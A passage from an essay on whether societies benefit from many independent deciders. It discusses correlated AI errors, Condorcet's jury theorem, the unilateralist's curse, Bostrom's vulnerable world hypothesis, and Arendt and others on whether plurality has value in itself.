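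Institutions can also make less independent decisions about people if they use related models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm used a language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

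Random ranking is again too generous a comparison, because 20 human recruiters would also tend to prefer the same strong applicants. Every firm in the simulation used the same job description, so some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job. If all the firms had also used the same model and prompt, they would have interviewed exactly the same people, and 75% of applicants would have had no interviews. Using different models therefore preserves a good deal of independence, even though the models are correlated.

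Different methods can also lead to similar conclusions. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) examines AI agents that carry out whole research projects, and its subtitle describes them as "methodologically diverse" and "empirically consistent". If different methods lead to the same finding, they may agree because it is true, as in *Free agreement*. But if the agents run on related models, a shared error could produce the same consistency.

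### From market shares to a whole society

A few companies supply most of the AI that businesses buy. The best figure available here comes second-hand from Hatmi, who cites a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025) that three providers receive 88% of businesses' spending on AI. Menlo Ventures is an investor, not a neutral statistical agency, and spending is an imperfect measure of use because some firms may run free models on their own computers. Hatmi also cites warnings from the Financial Stability Board and the European Systemic Risk Board about dependence on a few providers or similar models.

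With three providers holding 88% of the market, the effective number of providers at q = 2 is at most 3.9, even if the three have equal shares and the rest is split among many tiny competitors. If the providers' errors also had a correlation of 0.39, as on MNLI, the effective number would fall to 1.8. This would be the number of independent deciders among the world's businesses only if every business followed its provider completely, which they don't.

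How closely people follow their AI providers affects the effective number far more than the exact market shares do. Suppose part of the variation in each person's errors comes from their AI provider, and the rest is unrelated to anyone else's errors. The effective number then has the following upper limit, however many people there are.

| Share of the variation that comes from the AI provider | Highest possible effective number |
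|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 18 |
| 1% | 180 |

At 10%, AI would produce a correlation of about 0.05 between people's errors, less than the 0.08 in Kohli's data between people who merely answered the same ambiguous puzzles. A researcher who measured an effective number of 12 today could not tell how much of the dependence came from AI without knowing the effective number before people used AI.

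People relied on common sources such as newspapers, textbooks and search engines long before AI, so the effect of AI depends on what it replaces. If 10,000 towns each had one doctor whom everyone there trusted, and everyone switched to asking one of three AI models, each town would go from one adviser to three, but the country would go from 10,000 to three. A study of one town would show an increase in plurality, while a national study would show a collapse. Most of the experiments on creativity measure neither change, because they compare AI users with people working alone.

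The review that describes the chess study also mentions an analysis of 67.9 million research papers published between 1980 and 2024. It cites the analysis as another case in which AI helped individuals while narrowing what the group produced. However, scientists might study fewer topics and still judge the evidence on each one independently.

In Hatmi's own simulation of whole organisations, uncontrolled use of AI reduced average errors by 38% but increased the worst quarterly losses by 56%. The simulation assumes that employees defer to AI and that a crisis strikes when the AI is least reliable, so it shows how such losses could arise but doesn't measure how often they do.

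None of the studies described here measures the loss of independent deciders across a whole society. To measure this, researchers would need to find out how often people's decisions would change if an AI model's advice changed, and compare that with the influence of the sources people used before. They would need to do this for different kinds of decisions.

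## Whether many independent deciders make better and safer choices

Shared mistakes harm a group only if it would have done better with members whose mistakes were independent. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, gave the best-known mathematical argument that this independence helps groups.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. He assumed that the voters are equally reliable, that each is more likely than not to be right, and that their votes are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

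Even mediocre voters do well together. The following figures are for voters who are each right 60% of the time.

| Number of independent voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

Independent votes are like tosses of a coin that lands on the right answer 60% of the time. The majority of three tosses may well be wrong, but the majority of 101 is nearly always right. If all 101 voters copy a single source that is right 60% of the time, there is only one toss, and the majority is right 60% of the time.

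Large groups choose badly if their members do worse than chance. When each of 101 independent voters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, so independence helps only when voters have some ability to judge the question.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) that real groups never come close to being certain to decide correctly. Group members share influences, as the sunny-day jurors did, and these sometimes mislead most of them at once. A very large group is therefore about as reliable as the evidence its members share.

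Suppose the shared evidence points the right way in three-quarters of cases, and each voter is right 70% of the time in those cases. In the other quarter the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right 30% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 voters is right about 75% of the time, instead of the 98% it would reach if the voters were independent. Adding more voters makes no difference, because the majority is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading.

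### One excellent judge

One argument for letting a single person decide is that some people judge much better than others. A judge who is right 90% of the time is as reliable as a majority of about 40 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. If two of these voters join the judge in a committee of three with equal votes, the committee is right only 79% of the time. And if the voters share misleading evidence, as in the last example, no number of them can match a judge who recognizes that it is misleading.

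Differences in competence are the main threat to the claim that larger groups decide better, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The usual reply is that nobody can reliably identify the best judges. For example, a rule that let only university graduates vote might exclude people who judge just as well. The political philosopher David Estlund adds that those excluded could reasonably object, because nobody can establish competence beyond reasonable doubt.

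Even if everyone knew who the best judge was, somebody would still have to notice that judge's errors. Suppose the 90% judge decides every case alone while eleven independent voters, each right 60% of the time, record what they would have decided. Their majority is right only 75% of the time, so letting it overrule the judge would cause more errors. But the judge is wrong about 25% of the time when the majority disagrees, compared with about 3.5% when it agrees, so disagreement is a good reason to review a case. If the eleven had copied the judge, they would never have disagreed, and nobody would know which cases to review.

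Forecasting tournaments are a compromise between trusting a crowd and trusting its best member. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) describes how organisers combine many people's estimates, give more weight to some than to others, and put the top performers together in teams. The results are consistently better than the forecasts of individual experts. Organisers soon learn who forecasts well because the events are a few months or years away. However, finding the best judge of global catastrophes is much harder, because nobody has a long record of predicting them correctly.

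Yang and Sandberg also review experiments on how groups solve problems. Diverse groups often outperform homogeneous ones, and groups whose members are highly correlated tend to do worse. Conversation can help people correct one another or lead them all to the same mistake, depending on things like who talks to whom and how many people rely on others' opinions. These studies mostly examine diversity of knowledge and ways of thinking, which makes independent mistakes more likely but isn't the same as independence.

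### When following good advice makes the group worse

People can each become more accurate by following an opinion leader while their majority vote becomes less accurate. In a classical model of jury decisions, each voter copies the leader with some probability. For example, the leader might be right 90% of the time, and each of 101 voters might be right 60% of the time when deciding alone.

| Chance that a voter copies the adviser | Accuracy of each voter | Accuracy of the majority |
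|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 25% | 68% | 92% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

Each voter has a good reason to copy the adviser, but the more voters copy, the more the majority depends on whether the adviser is right. If every voter copies more than one time in six, the majority in a very large electorate will be wrong whenever the adviser is. On one set of puzzles, the majority vote of Kohli's panel of nine AI models did no better than the panel's best member, which shows how little voting can add when voters share mistakes.

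The table describes a group that has to reach one decision, but most of the questions people ask in *Shared adviser* are about their own lives and aren't put to a vote. If 101 patients have different illnesses, and the adviser is right about 90% of them, the patients will do much better following the advice than relying on their own judgement. But when the adviser is wrong, there may be nobody left whose different choice would reveal the mistake.

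The argument that many independent deciders choose more accurately is strong for shared decisions, such as elections and verdicts, but weaker for private decisions, where having many deciders helps mainly by making mistakes easier to detect.

### Experiments in living

Condorcet's theorem applies only if there is a correct answer. A defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers in the same sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a standard the society had settled before the vote would be enough, even if no moral facts exist apart from people. Even then, voters might do worse than chance on moral questions. In a society where nearly everyone has grown up with slavery, for example, a majority would probably vote to keep it.

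John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues for variety without relying on majorities. Mill wanted people to be free to try different "experiments in living", as long as they did not injure others, so that everyone could see which ways of life worked. He credited Europe's progress to its "plurality of paths" and worried that Europeans were becoming too alike. His contrast with a China that had supposedly stood still now looks wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

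An experiment in living needs only one society to try it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each society has a 1% chance of trying a valuable reform in a given century. If 200 societies decide independently, the chance that at least one tries it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If all 200 follow one source, the chance is still 1%.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar case for a "morally exploratory world", in which societies keep trying different values and institutions before any of them become permanent. Past societies confidently accepted practices that now seem terrible, above all slavery, and present ones have probably made comparable mistakes. MacAskill thinks variety will lead to better values only if people can also argue freely and move to places they prefer, so that a way of life spreads because it is better and not because its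 supporters have a larger army.

Exploration therefore requires societies to stay independent long enough to try different things, and then to learn from one another. In *Scattered survivors*, fifty settlements might run fifty experiments, but the one that found the best way to govern itself could not tell the others. If everyone copied the first promising idea, on the other hand, the experiments would stop too soon. Discussion within a group similarly gives each member more sources to draw on but makes the members' sources more alike.

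The economist Robin Hanson thinks the world has already lost too much of this variety. In his essays on what he calls *cultural drift*, he argues that human cultures used to improve as species do, because there were very many of them and those with harmful norms tended to die out or lose members to others. Over the last few centuries, he says, they have merged into a few large cultures, and increasingly into one global elite culture. Peace and wealth have also made it easier for cultures with harmful norms to survive. A culture's norms can then get worse for generations without a rival replacing it. He points to falling birth rates as the main sign of this.

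Hanson counts cultures rather than individuals. Eight billion people could think for themselves about most things and still share norms about family and status, and he thinks those norms would then be vulnerable to drift. He worries less about technology and business methods, because firms within one culture can try different ones and the failures go bankrupt. His evidence is open to question, since low birth rates may have other causes, such as housing costs or better contraception. The competition he describes also favours cultures that last and grow, which are not necessarily the ones in which people live well. For example, a cruel culture could outgrow a kinder one because its families are larger.

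That is one form of a more general objection, that variety preserves bad values as well as good ones. Suppose 200 countries decide independently whether to keep slavery, and each has a 10% chance of keeping it. About 20 of them will, and the chance that none does is less than one in a billion. If one world authority with the same 10% chance decided for everyone, there would be a 90% chance of ending slavery everywhere.

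The expected proportion of countries with slavery is 10% in both worlds. With 200 deciders, slavery will almost certainly persist in some countries but not all. With one decider, a mistake would affect the whole world and, as in a bad singleton, nobody outside could help correct it. Plurality has the advantage if the free countries gradually persuade the others, but little or none if bad practices are as likely to spread as good ones. Abolition did spread, but partly because Britain used its navy and diplomacy to suppress the slave trade, overriding other people's independent choices.

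### Parts that fail separately

Plurality may also help civilisation survive its mistakes. Chin and colleagues argue that civilisation has always been resilient because its many peoples, institutions and ways of doing things fail for unrelated reasons, so no single shock can bring them all down. They compare this with a diverse ecosystem, where the conditions that cause one species to decline affect other species differently. A population that relies on a single crop lacks this protection, so one strain of blight can cause a famine.

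Suppose a civilisation has ten independent parts, each with a 10% chance of collapsing. The chance that all ten collapse is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the whole civilisation were one unit with the same weakness, the chance would be one in ten.

Figures like one in ten billion are valid only if the parts fail independently. If there is a 1% chance of a shock that would destroy all ten parts at once, the chance of total collapse is at least 1%, which is a hundred million times the calculated figure. An asteroid would be a shock of this kind. Independent judgement would not change where it landed, although a few independent-minded governments might have stored enough food to get through the years that followed. Plurality protects much better against disasters that result from a shared decision, such as a ruinous economic policy that every country would otherwise have adopted.

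The parts must also be able to survive one another's failures. If ten independent parts each have a 10% chance of collapsing, the chance that at least one collapses is 65%. If one collapse brings down the rest, as can happen when banks owe one another money, the ten parts are far more dangerous than a single one.

Chin and colleagues worry that AI is making civilisation less resilient. As people hand more decisions to a few similar models, a few mistakes shared by those models could replace the many unrelated mistakes people make. They cite a run of failures in Amazon's online store in March 2026, after the company had made its own AI coding tool mandatory for most of its engineers. Internal documents linked the failures to code changes that engineers had made with AI, though Amazon disputed that its AI tools were at fault. Either way, one company's failures are weak evidence about how fragile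 a civilisation is. The argument rests mostly on comparisons with ecosystems and finance, which make it plausible but don't show how much resilience the world has lost.

Their proposed remedy comes from banking. Regulators sort the world's most important banks into five categories and require banks in the higher categories to hold more capital. They keep the top category empty to deter any bank from growing into it. Governments could similarly impose heavier obligations on an AI company as more of society came to depend on it.

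### When one actor is enough

The resilience argument applies only to disasters that require every decider to fail. Others happen if a majority fails, or if just one does. The next table compares one decider with ten independent deciders, each with a 10% chance of making a disastrous choice.

| Number who must go wrong | Chance of disaster with one decider | Chance of disaster with ten |
|---|---|---|
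| All of them | 10% | One in ten billion |
| More than half | 10% | About one in 7,000 |
| Any one of them | 10% | 65% |

In the last row, plurality is a danger. If 200 independent actors each had a 1% chance of destroying everyone, the chance of disaster would be about 87%. The calculation is the same as for the 200 societies that might try a valuable reform. To bring the total risk down to 1%, each actor's risk would have to fall to about one in 20,000.

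In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks whether technology could put the world in this position. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been one if anyone had been able to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Somebody would then have destroyed a city out of hatred, for revenge, as part of an extortion plot or just to see what happened.

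The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide variety of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than half, lasting over a decade. This is a lower threshold than existential catastrophe.

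The variety of motives matters because of a small group that Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so meant great loss to themselves. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He suggests that persuading half of them to change their minds would reduce this kind of risk by perhaps only 5% or 10%, because with some technologies one such person might be enough.

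He finds better policing and stronger global governance more promising as general protection. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officials can send a drone or the police. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He also mentions measures that would reduce "the effective number of independent actors" through coordination. The phrase closely resembles an effective number of deciders, but he is concerned with how many actors can do something terrible on their own, not how many people judge for themselves.

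Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to confidently reject it. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance because he considers them well known. He therefore gives a reason to take one danger of plurality seriously, but does not show that the world should give up plurality.

Concentrating power would also give little protection against some of the accidents he describes. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test to release the energy of 6 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. A world authority could make the same kind of mistake, and there might be fewer people outside it to check the calculation.

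### Well-meaning people who act alone

A single actor can cause harm without wanting to. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want to do good but disagree about whether an initiative would help. If each can go ahead without the others' consent, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who wanted some hunting and a reminder of home, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

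In the model, each of N agents estimates the initiative's true value with an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead with it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would go ahead 16% of the time, and with four agents the chance that at least one would go ahead is about 50%. One of the paper's examples about cooling the Earth with aerosols has twenty countries, and with that many agents the chance is 97%.

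Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as the obverse of Condorcet's theorem. As a group of independent judges grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, so decisions that depend on the average improve. But its highest estimate tends to get further above the truth, so decisions that depend on the most optimistic member get worse. The problem is reversed when any member can block an initiative, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. The most pessimistic member then decides, which is why a sensible amendment to the treaty among 200 states would almost certainly fail.

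Cautious agents can reduce the curse without consulting one another. Each can ask how good the initiative is likely to be if everyone else has decided against it, because the agent's own decision makes a difference only in that case. In a version of the model where initiatives are worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1, two agents do best if each acts only when it estimates the value at more than 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. In practice, people could rarely make this calculation, because they seldom know how many others could act or how large everyone's errors are.

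### Shared rules and separate judgements

A group can also agree on a rule for who may act. The next table compares four such rules for five independent agents, using one initiative with a true value of −1 and another with a true value of 1. The size of the error is the same as before.

| Rule | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Beneficial initiative goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | Over 99.9% |
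| One chosen agent decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Letting one agent decide is much safer than letting anyone act, but a majority vote is better than a single decider in both columns. The vote combines five separate judgements into one decision. If all five agents had copied the same source, every rule would produce the same result as a single decider, so the advantage of voting comes entirely from the voters' independence.

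Bostrom and colleagues call for a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to offset the unilateralist's curse. They may defer to a law, vote or other procedure when they act while still believing it reached the wrong answer, which the paper summarizes as "comply in action, defy in thought". Mill similarly thought that people should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

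Biologists followed a shared rule of this kind in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA that combines genetic material from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Scientists could wait without changing their minds about the danger. But only a limited number of trained people could do this research, and they cared what their colleagues thought of them, so the case is weak evidence about whether a voluntary rule would restrain millions of strangers.

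The principle might also have prevented much progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit that the principle also seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, cites their concession that, judging by history, it is far from clear that conformity would have made things better.

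The 2016 paper replies that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. Past scholars may also have been so deferential to authority that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. The 2013 version adds that the many successes of science might amount to a single bet on innovation that happened to succeed. If so, history contains many examples, but their effective number is small because they are not independent. These replies make the historical record weaker evidence against conformity than it first appears, though they don't show that conformity would have been better on the whole.

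The outcome of a vote depends on who gets to vote. A vote among everyone affected by the Vietnam War might have supported Ellsberg, but a vote among officials with security clearance would not have. The 2013 paper also warns that conformity could help groups that are already powerful, such as an alliance of mafia bosses that would otherwise keep losing members. It is therefore worth checking whether a group represents those who would bear the consequences before asking people to comply with it.

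No voluntary rule will stop someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. If few people can obtain the means, a government can restrict access without watching everyone. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. Fewer people would then have the independent power to make a pathogen, but anyone could still think and say what they liked about the policy. If the means were as common as glass and batteries, prevention might require watching everyone, perhaps through devices with cameras and microphones. People who knew that officials could hear every conversation might stop voicing unpopular opinions and perhaps eventually stop forming them, in which case a rule against dangerous acts would also have begun to make people's judgements less independent.

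An authority strong enough to enforce such rules might itself become dangerous, as Caplan warned about world government. Suppose, using invented figures, that an authority would prevent every disaster that 200 independent actors could cause, but had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, which would be just as bad as a disaster. If each actor had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster without the authority would be 87%, so having the authority would be much safer. If each actor's chance were 0.01%, the chance of at least one disaster would be 2%, so having the authority would be more dangerous. The two risks are equal when each actor's chance of causing a disaster is about one in 4,000. Nobody knows whether the real chance for any technology is above or below that.

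The case for plurality is therefore much stronger for judgement than for power. Many independent judgements improve a decision when people have some competence, their errors have different causes, and some procedure combines their views or lets them learn from one another. Having many independent holders of power is an advantage if the others survive when one fails, but it is dangerous if any one of them could destroy the rest. Shared rules can preserve independent judgement while limiting power, as long as few people are able to cause such destruction or nearly all of those who can are willing to comply.

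## Whether plurality has value in itself

Independent deciders are useful because they can correct one another's mistakes and because one can fail without the others failing. But suppose we improve *Shared adviser* so that its single decider, the adviser, never makes a mistake, breaks down or serves anyone's private interests, and people are exactly as happy and safe as if they thought for themselves. If that world would still lack something valuable, plurality has value in itself; otherwise, it is valuable only for its effects.

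Such a world is hard to judge fairly because nobody has met a perfect adviser. People's unease about it may come only from doubt that the adviser is as good as described. Anyone who thinks plurality has value in itself therefore needs to explain what that world lacks.

### Arendt on plurality and birth

Hannah Arendt, who came to the United States in 1941 as a refugee from Nazism, gave one of the fullest explanations of why plurality might have value in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt*, she is best known for *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), about the Nazi and Stalinist regimes, and *The Human Condition* (1958), about the basic kinds of human activity.

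In *The Human Condition*, Arendt distinguishes three human activities: labour, work and action. Labour keeps the body alive, as growing food does. Work makes durable things, such as tables. Action takes place directly between people, as when they found a republic. Action depends on plurality, the fact that "men, not Man, live on the earth". All people are alike in being human, but no one is the same as anyone else who has ever lived or ever will. *Hannah Arendt and the Notion of Plurality* quotes another passage in which she calls distinctness and equality the two elements that make up political bodies.

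Arendt ties plurality to birth, because each newborn arrives as a stranger who can begin something new. She calls this condition *natality* and suggests it may be the central idea of political thought.

A lone decider could not act in Arendt's sense of the word. She writes that action needs other people just as making things needs materials from nature, and she dismisses as superstition the belief that a "strong man" is strong because he stands alone. The mind in *Merged mind* could grow food and build bridges, but it would have nobody to persuade, forgive or surprise.

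*Copies* is almost as bad at first. Arendt writes that action would be an unnecessary luxury if people were "endlessly reproducible repetitions of the same model", because their nature would be as predictable as that of any other thing. She contrasts the Genesis account in which God creates male and female together with the one in which he creates Adam and the human multitude comes from multiplying him. The multitude in *Copies* also comes from multiplication.

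The Marginalian (2017), a website about books and ideas, quotes a passage that helps explain what the copies lack. According to the passage, two pebbles are only separate objects and two sparrows also differ from each other, but only people can express their differences and communicate themselves to others. On their first morning, the copies are like the pebbles, separate but not yet different. They become distinct as their lives diverge, since a copy that has spent twenty years at sea has something of its own to tell the others.

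### "One Man of gigantic dimensions"

Arendt describes how a regime could destroy plurality in *Ideology and Terror*, a chapter in later editions of *The Origins of Totalitarianism*. She first distinguishes totalitarian rule from ordinary tyranny. She argues that laws set boundaries between people and keep channels open between them. A tyrant removes the boundaries and leaves a desert of fear and suspicion. People can no longer act together, but in their private lives they can still think and make things.

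Totalitarian terror also destroys private life. It replaces the boundaries between people with a "band of iron" that presses them together so tightly that their plurality seems to have disappeared into "One Man of gigantic dimensions". The rulers claim to be carrying out a law of nature, such as the survival of superior races, or a law of history, such as the victory of one class. Anything that individuals begin for themselves can only slow this process. Because every birth is another possible beginning, terror has to continue even after all opposition has ended.

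Ideology makes people help control themselves. Arendt uses the word "ideology" for a system of thought whose followers deduce everything from one premise and learn nothing from experience. She thinks this helps explain why some victims of Stalin's purges confessed to crimes they had not committed. They had accepted that the party was always right about history, and refusing to confess would have contradicted the belief that gave their lives meaning. She writes that totalitarian education aims to destroy people's capacity to form convictions.

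Her phrase "One Man" describes a limit that no regime had reached. She doubts that totalitarian governments ever rid people of the love of freedom. She says terror could fully make people into one only if it ruled the whole Earth, and even then children would go on being born.

### Why Arendt's plurality is not a statistic

Arendt asks whether people can meet as equals, show who they are and begin things with one another. The effective number of deciders measures only how far people's judgements vary together.

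A population can have a high effective number and very little plurality in Arendt's sense. Suppose eight billion hermits sit in separate cells and answer questions without ever meeting. If their errors are uncorrelated, their effective number is eight billion, but they cannot act together. Now suppose twelve old friends have argued every week for thirty years, and their errors have become correlated at 0.3. By Kish's formula their effective number is only 2.8, but they may be as plural in Arendt's sense as any other twelve people.

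Having many independent deciders is therefore not enough for plurality in Arendt's sense. A world with only one decider would still lack it, so on her account something is missing from *Merged mind*. Something is also missing from *Shared adviser* if people there have stopped beginning anything of their own.

That makes plurality valuable in itself only if action is worth having apart from what it achieves. Someone with no interest in public life might reasonably doubt that it is. Arendt does not say that people would stop being human without action, and she denies that any list of human activities gives the essence of human existence. Yet in a footnote about attempts to treat people as raw material, she says they can only kill man as man, though not necessarily as a living organism. If she is right, people could all survive an event that destroyed much of what made them matter.

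### The separateness of persons

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), both appealed to the fact that people are separate, though they disagreed about most political questions. Rawls objected that utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total or average welfare, treats a whole society as though it were one person. Maria may sensibly have a painful operation this year so that she can walk next year, because she also gets the benefit, but if she suffers so that Tom can walk, she gets nothing in return.

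Nozick added that there are only different people, each with one life to lead, and no larger social being that accepts a loss in one part for a gain in another. He concluded that people have rights that others may not violate, even to produce more good overall.

Rawls's objection concerns separate persons, who need not be independent deciders, so it is not a defence of plurality. In *Copies*, suppose someone tortured one copy because it made all the others slightly happier. The victim would get nothing in return, even though the beneficiaries were exactly like her. The objection therefore applies to eight billion copies as fully as to eight billion different people, although the number of independent judgements among the copies is close to one. It also applies fully in *Shared adviser*, where each person still has a life of their own.

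The objection does not apply in *Merged mind*. If there is only one subject, causing pain in one body for the sake of pleasure in another is like the woman's operation. Rawls accused utilitarians of mistaking society for a single person, but merging would turn society into a single person.

The separateness of persons is a strong reason not to force anyone to merge. But it is a principle about how to treat separate people, so we cannot infer from it whether a world with many people is better than a world that has always contained just one.

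### Variety among lives

The usual theories in population ethics compare worlds only by how many lives they contain and how well each life goes. They therefore rank eight billion copies living identical happy lives as equal to eight billion equally happy people living different lives, though many people would find the second world better.

Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that variety adds value. He held that although an angel is better than a stone, a universe that contains angels and other things is better than one that contains only angels. In *Value and Population Size* (1983), the philosopher Thomas Hurka made the related proposal that an extra person adds more value to a small population than to a large one. Someone who cares about variety could say instead that an extra life adds less value the more it resembles existing lives.

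Suppose the first happy life of a certain kind is worth 1, an exact repetition adds a half, the next adds a quarter, and so on. Eight billion copies would then be worth slightly less than 2, while eight billion lives of different kinds would be worth eight billion. Replacing all those different people with copies of one person would destroy nearly all the value in the world, even if total happiness stayed the same.

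The same rule implies that eight billion identical lives of agony would be less than twice as bad as one, which is very hard to believe. The rule also fits badly with Bostrom and Shulman's tentative view that running a conscious program twice produces twice as much experience. One could instead count everyone's welfare in full and add a bonus for variety. A world of copies would then be worse than a varied world by the size of the bonus, which nobody knows how to set. The bonus would also have to exclude bad lives, because otherwise adding a new kind of misery could improve the world.

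Even if variety is valuable, it does not require many deciders, since the adviser in *Shared adviser* could guide each person into a different life. Someone who objects to this would have to value only the variety that people create for themselves. That view supports plurality, but mainly because it already assumes that independent choice is valuable.

### The welfarist reply

According to *welfarism*, how good a world is depends only on how well the lives in it go. On this view, a fall in the number of deciders is bad only if it makes lives go worse. A welfarist can ask who is worse off under the perfect adviser. If nobody is, it is hard to say what is wrong with the arrangement.

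Welfarists can also explain why the complaint feels convincing. Real concentrations of judgement and power have been dangerous, so people have good reason to fear them, and the fear may remain even when they imagine the danger gone. This explanation weakens the intuition but does not refute it. Similarly, death may still be bad for people even if they fear it because that fear helped their ancestors survive.

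The welfarist verdict depends on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure and pain matter, the perfect adviser in *Shared adviser* does no harm, because the example stipulates that people are equally happy. If it is good for people to get what they want, the adviser harms those who want to decide for themselves. If running one's own life is good for people whether or not they want it, the adviser may harm everyone.

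Nozick's example of the *experience machine* supports the idea that happiness is not enough. The machine would give people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Many would refuse to spend their lives in it, apparently because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were. Someone who trusts that reaction might also want to make decisions, not just have good ones made for them.

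A welfarist can therefore agree that something is missing under a perfect adviser, but would describe it as a loss within each person's life. On this view, the eight-billionth person to hand over all decisions loses about as much as the first. Someone who values plurality in itself would say that the last few handovers matter far more, because the world then loses its only remaining independent judgements.

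*Merged mind* is more complicated for a welfarist because merging may change the number of people who can be happy. Suppose eight billion people have one unit of welfare each, and merging leaves one subject who is as happy as any of them was. Average welfare stays at 1, but total welfare falls from eight billion to 1. To keep the total the same, the merged mind would have to be eight billion times as well off as a person. That would make it resemble Nozick's *utility monster*, an imaginary being that gets so much more welfare from resources than anyone else that utilitarians ought to give it everything.

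The fall may be smaller if each of the eight billion brains still produces as much experience as before, though nobody knows how to measure that. Either way, the welfarist's verdict depends on how much experience there is and who has it, which is separate from how many deciders remain.

### The case for a hivemind

Danaher and Petersen argue that merging might be a good future for people. They imagine visitors like the Borg, the *Star Trek* species that absorbs other civilisations by force, except that these visitors ask permission. They want readers to take the possibility seriously, but do not claim that everyone should accept.

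They begin with the premise that minds can merge to different degrees. Besides rational unity (shared beliefs, desires and plans), minds could have *phenomenological unity*, or shared experiences. A company has some rational unity without any common experience. Two people who felt the same toothache but disagreed about seeing a dentist would have some phenomenological unity without much rational unity. They define a hivemind broadly as any case where people together form a further agent of some moral significance, and narrowly as one where the members have dissolved into the group and have no separate moral value.

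Because these kinds of unity come in degrees, Danaher and Petersen think people could move towards a hivemind gradually. Parents already coordinate by text message and share photographs of what they see. A later device might let a grandmother watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes. These steps may well be improvements, but this does not show that the last one would be, since gradual changes can add up to a completely different state.

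Danaher and Petersen's argument from *axiological openness*, or openness about what is valuable, starts from the fact that past societies accepted slavery, as does MacAskill's case for moral exploration. They conclude that people today should be open to the possibility that some of their values are wrong, including the belief that individuals matter most. They add that this belief is fairly recent and is strongest in the West. Ancient Greek societies gave priority to the family and the state, and some Buddhist traditions deny that there is a self.

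That is a good reason to examine the hivemind, but it is not evidence that a hivemind would be better. The abolition of slavery is an awkward example because it gave more people the standing of individuals. The authors accept that openness needs limits and judge the hivemind by goods that most people already recognise.

### Intimacy, impartiality and meaning

Danaher and Petersen set a modest standard, under which a hivemind need not preserve everything good about individual life, provided its benefits make up for the losses.

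Their first proposed benefit is intimacy. Friends and lovers try to know each other fully, but something always stays hidden, and sharing experiences directly could remove that barrier. Critics might object that intimacy needs two people. The authors reply that a loose hivemind would still contain two, and that it is at least disputable whether a complete merger would lose anything essential. The reply works well for the loose version, but a complete merger leaves no second person to be close to. The absence of a barrier is not enough for intimacy, since a single person has no such barrier within herself and is not normally considered an example of perfect intimacy.

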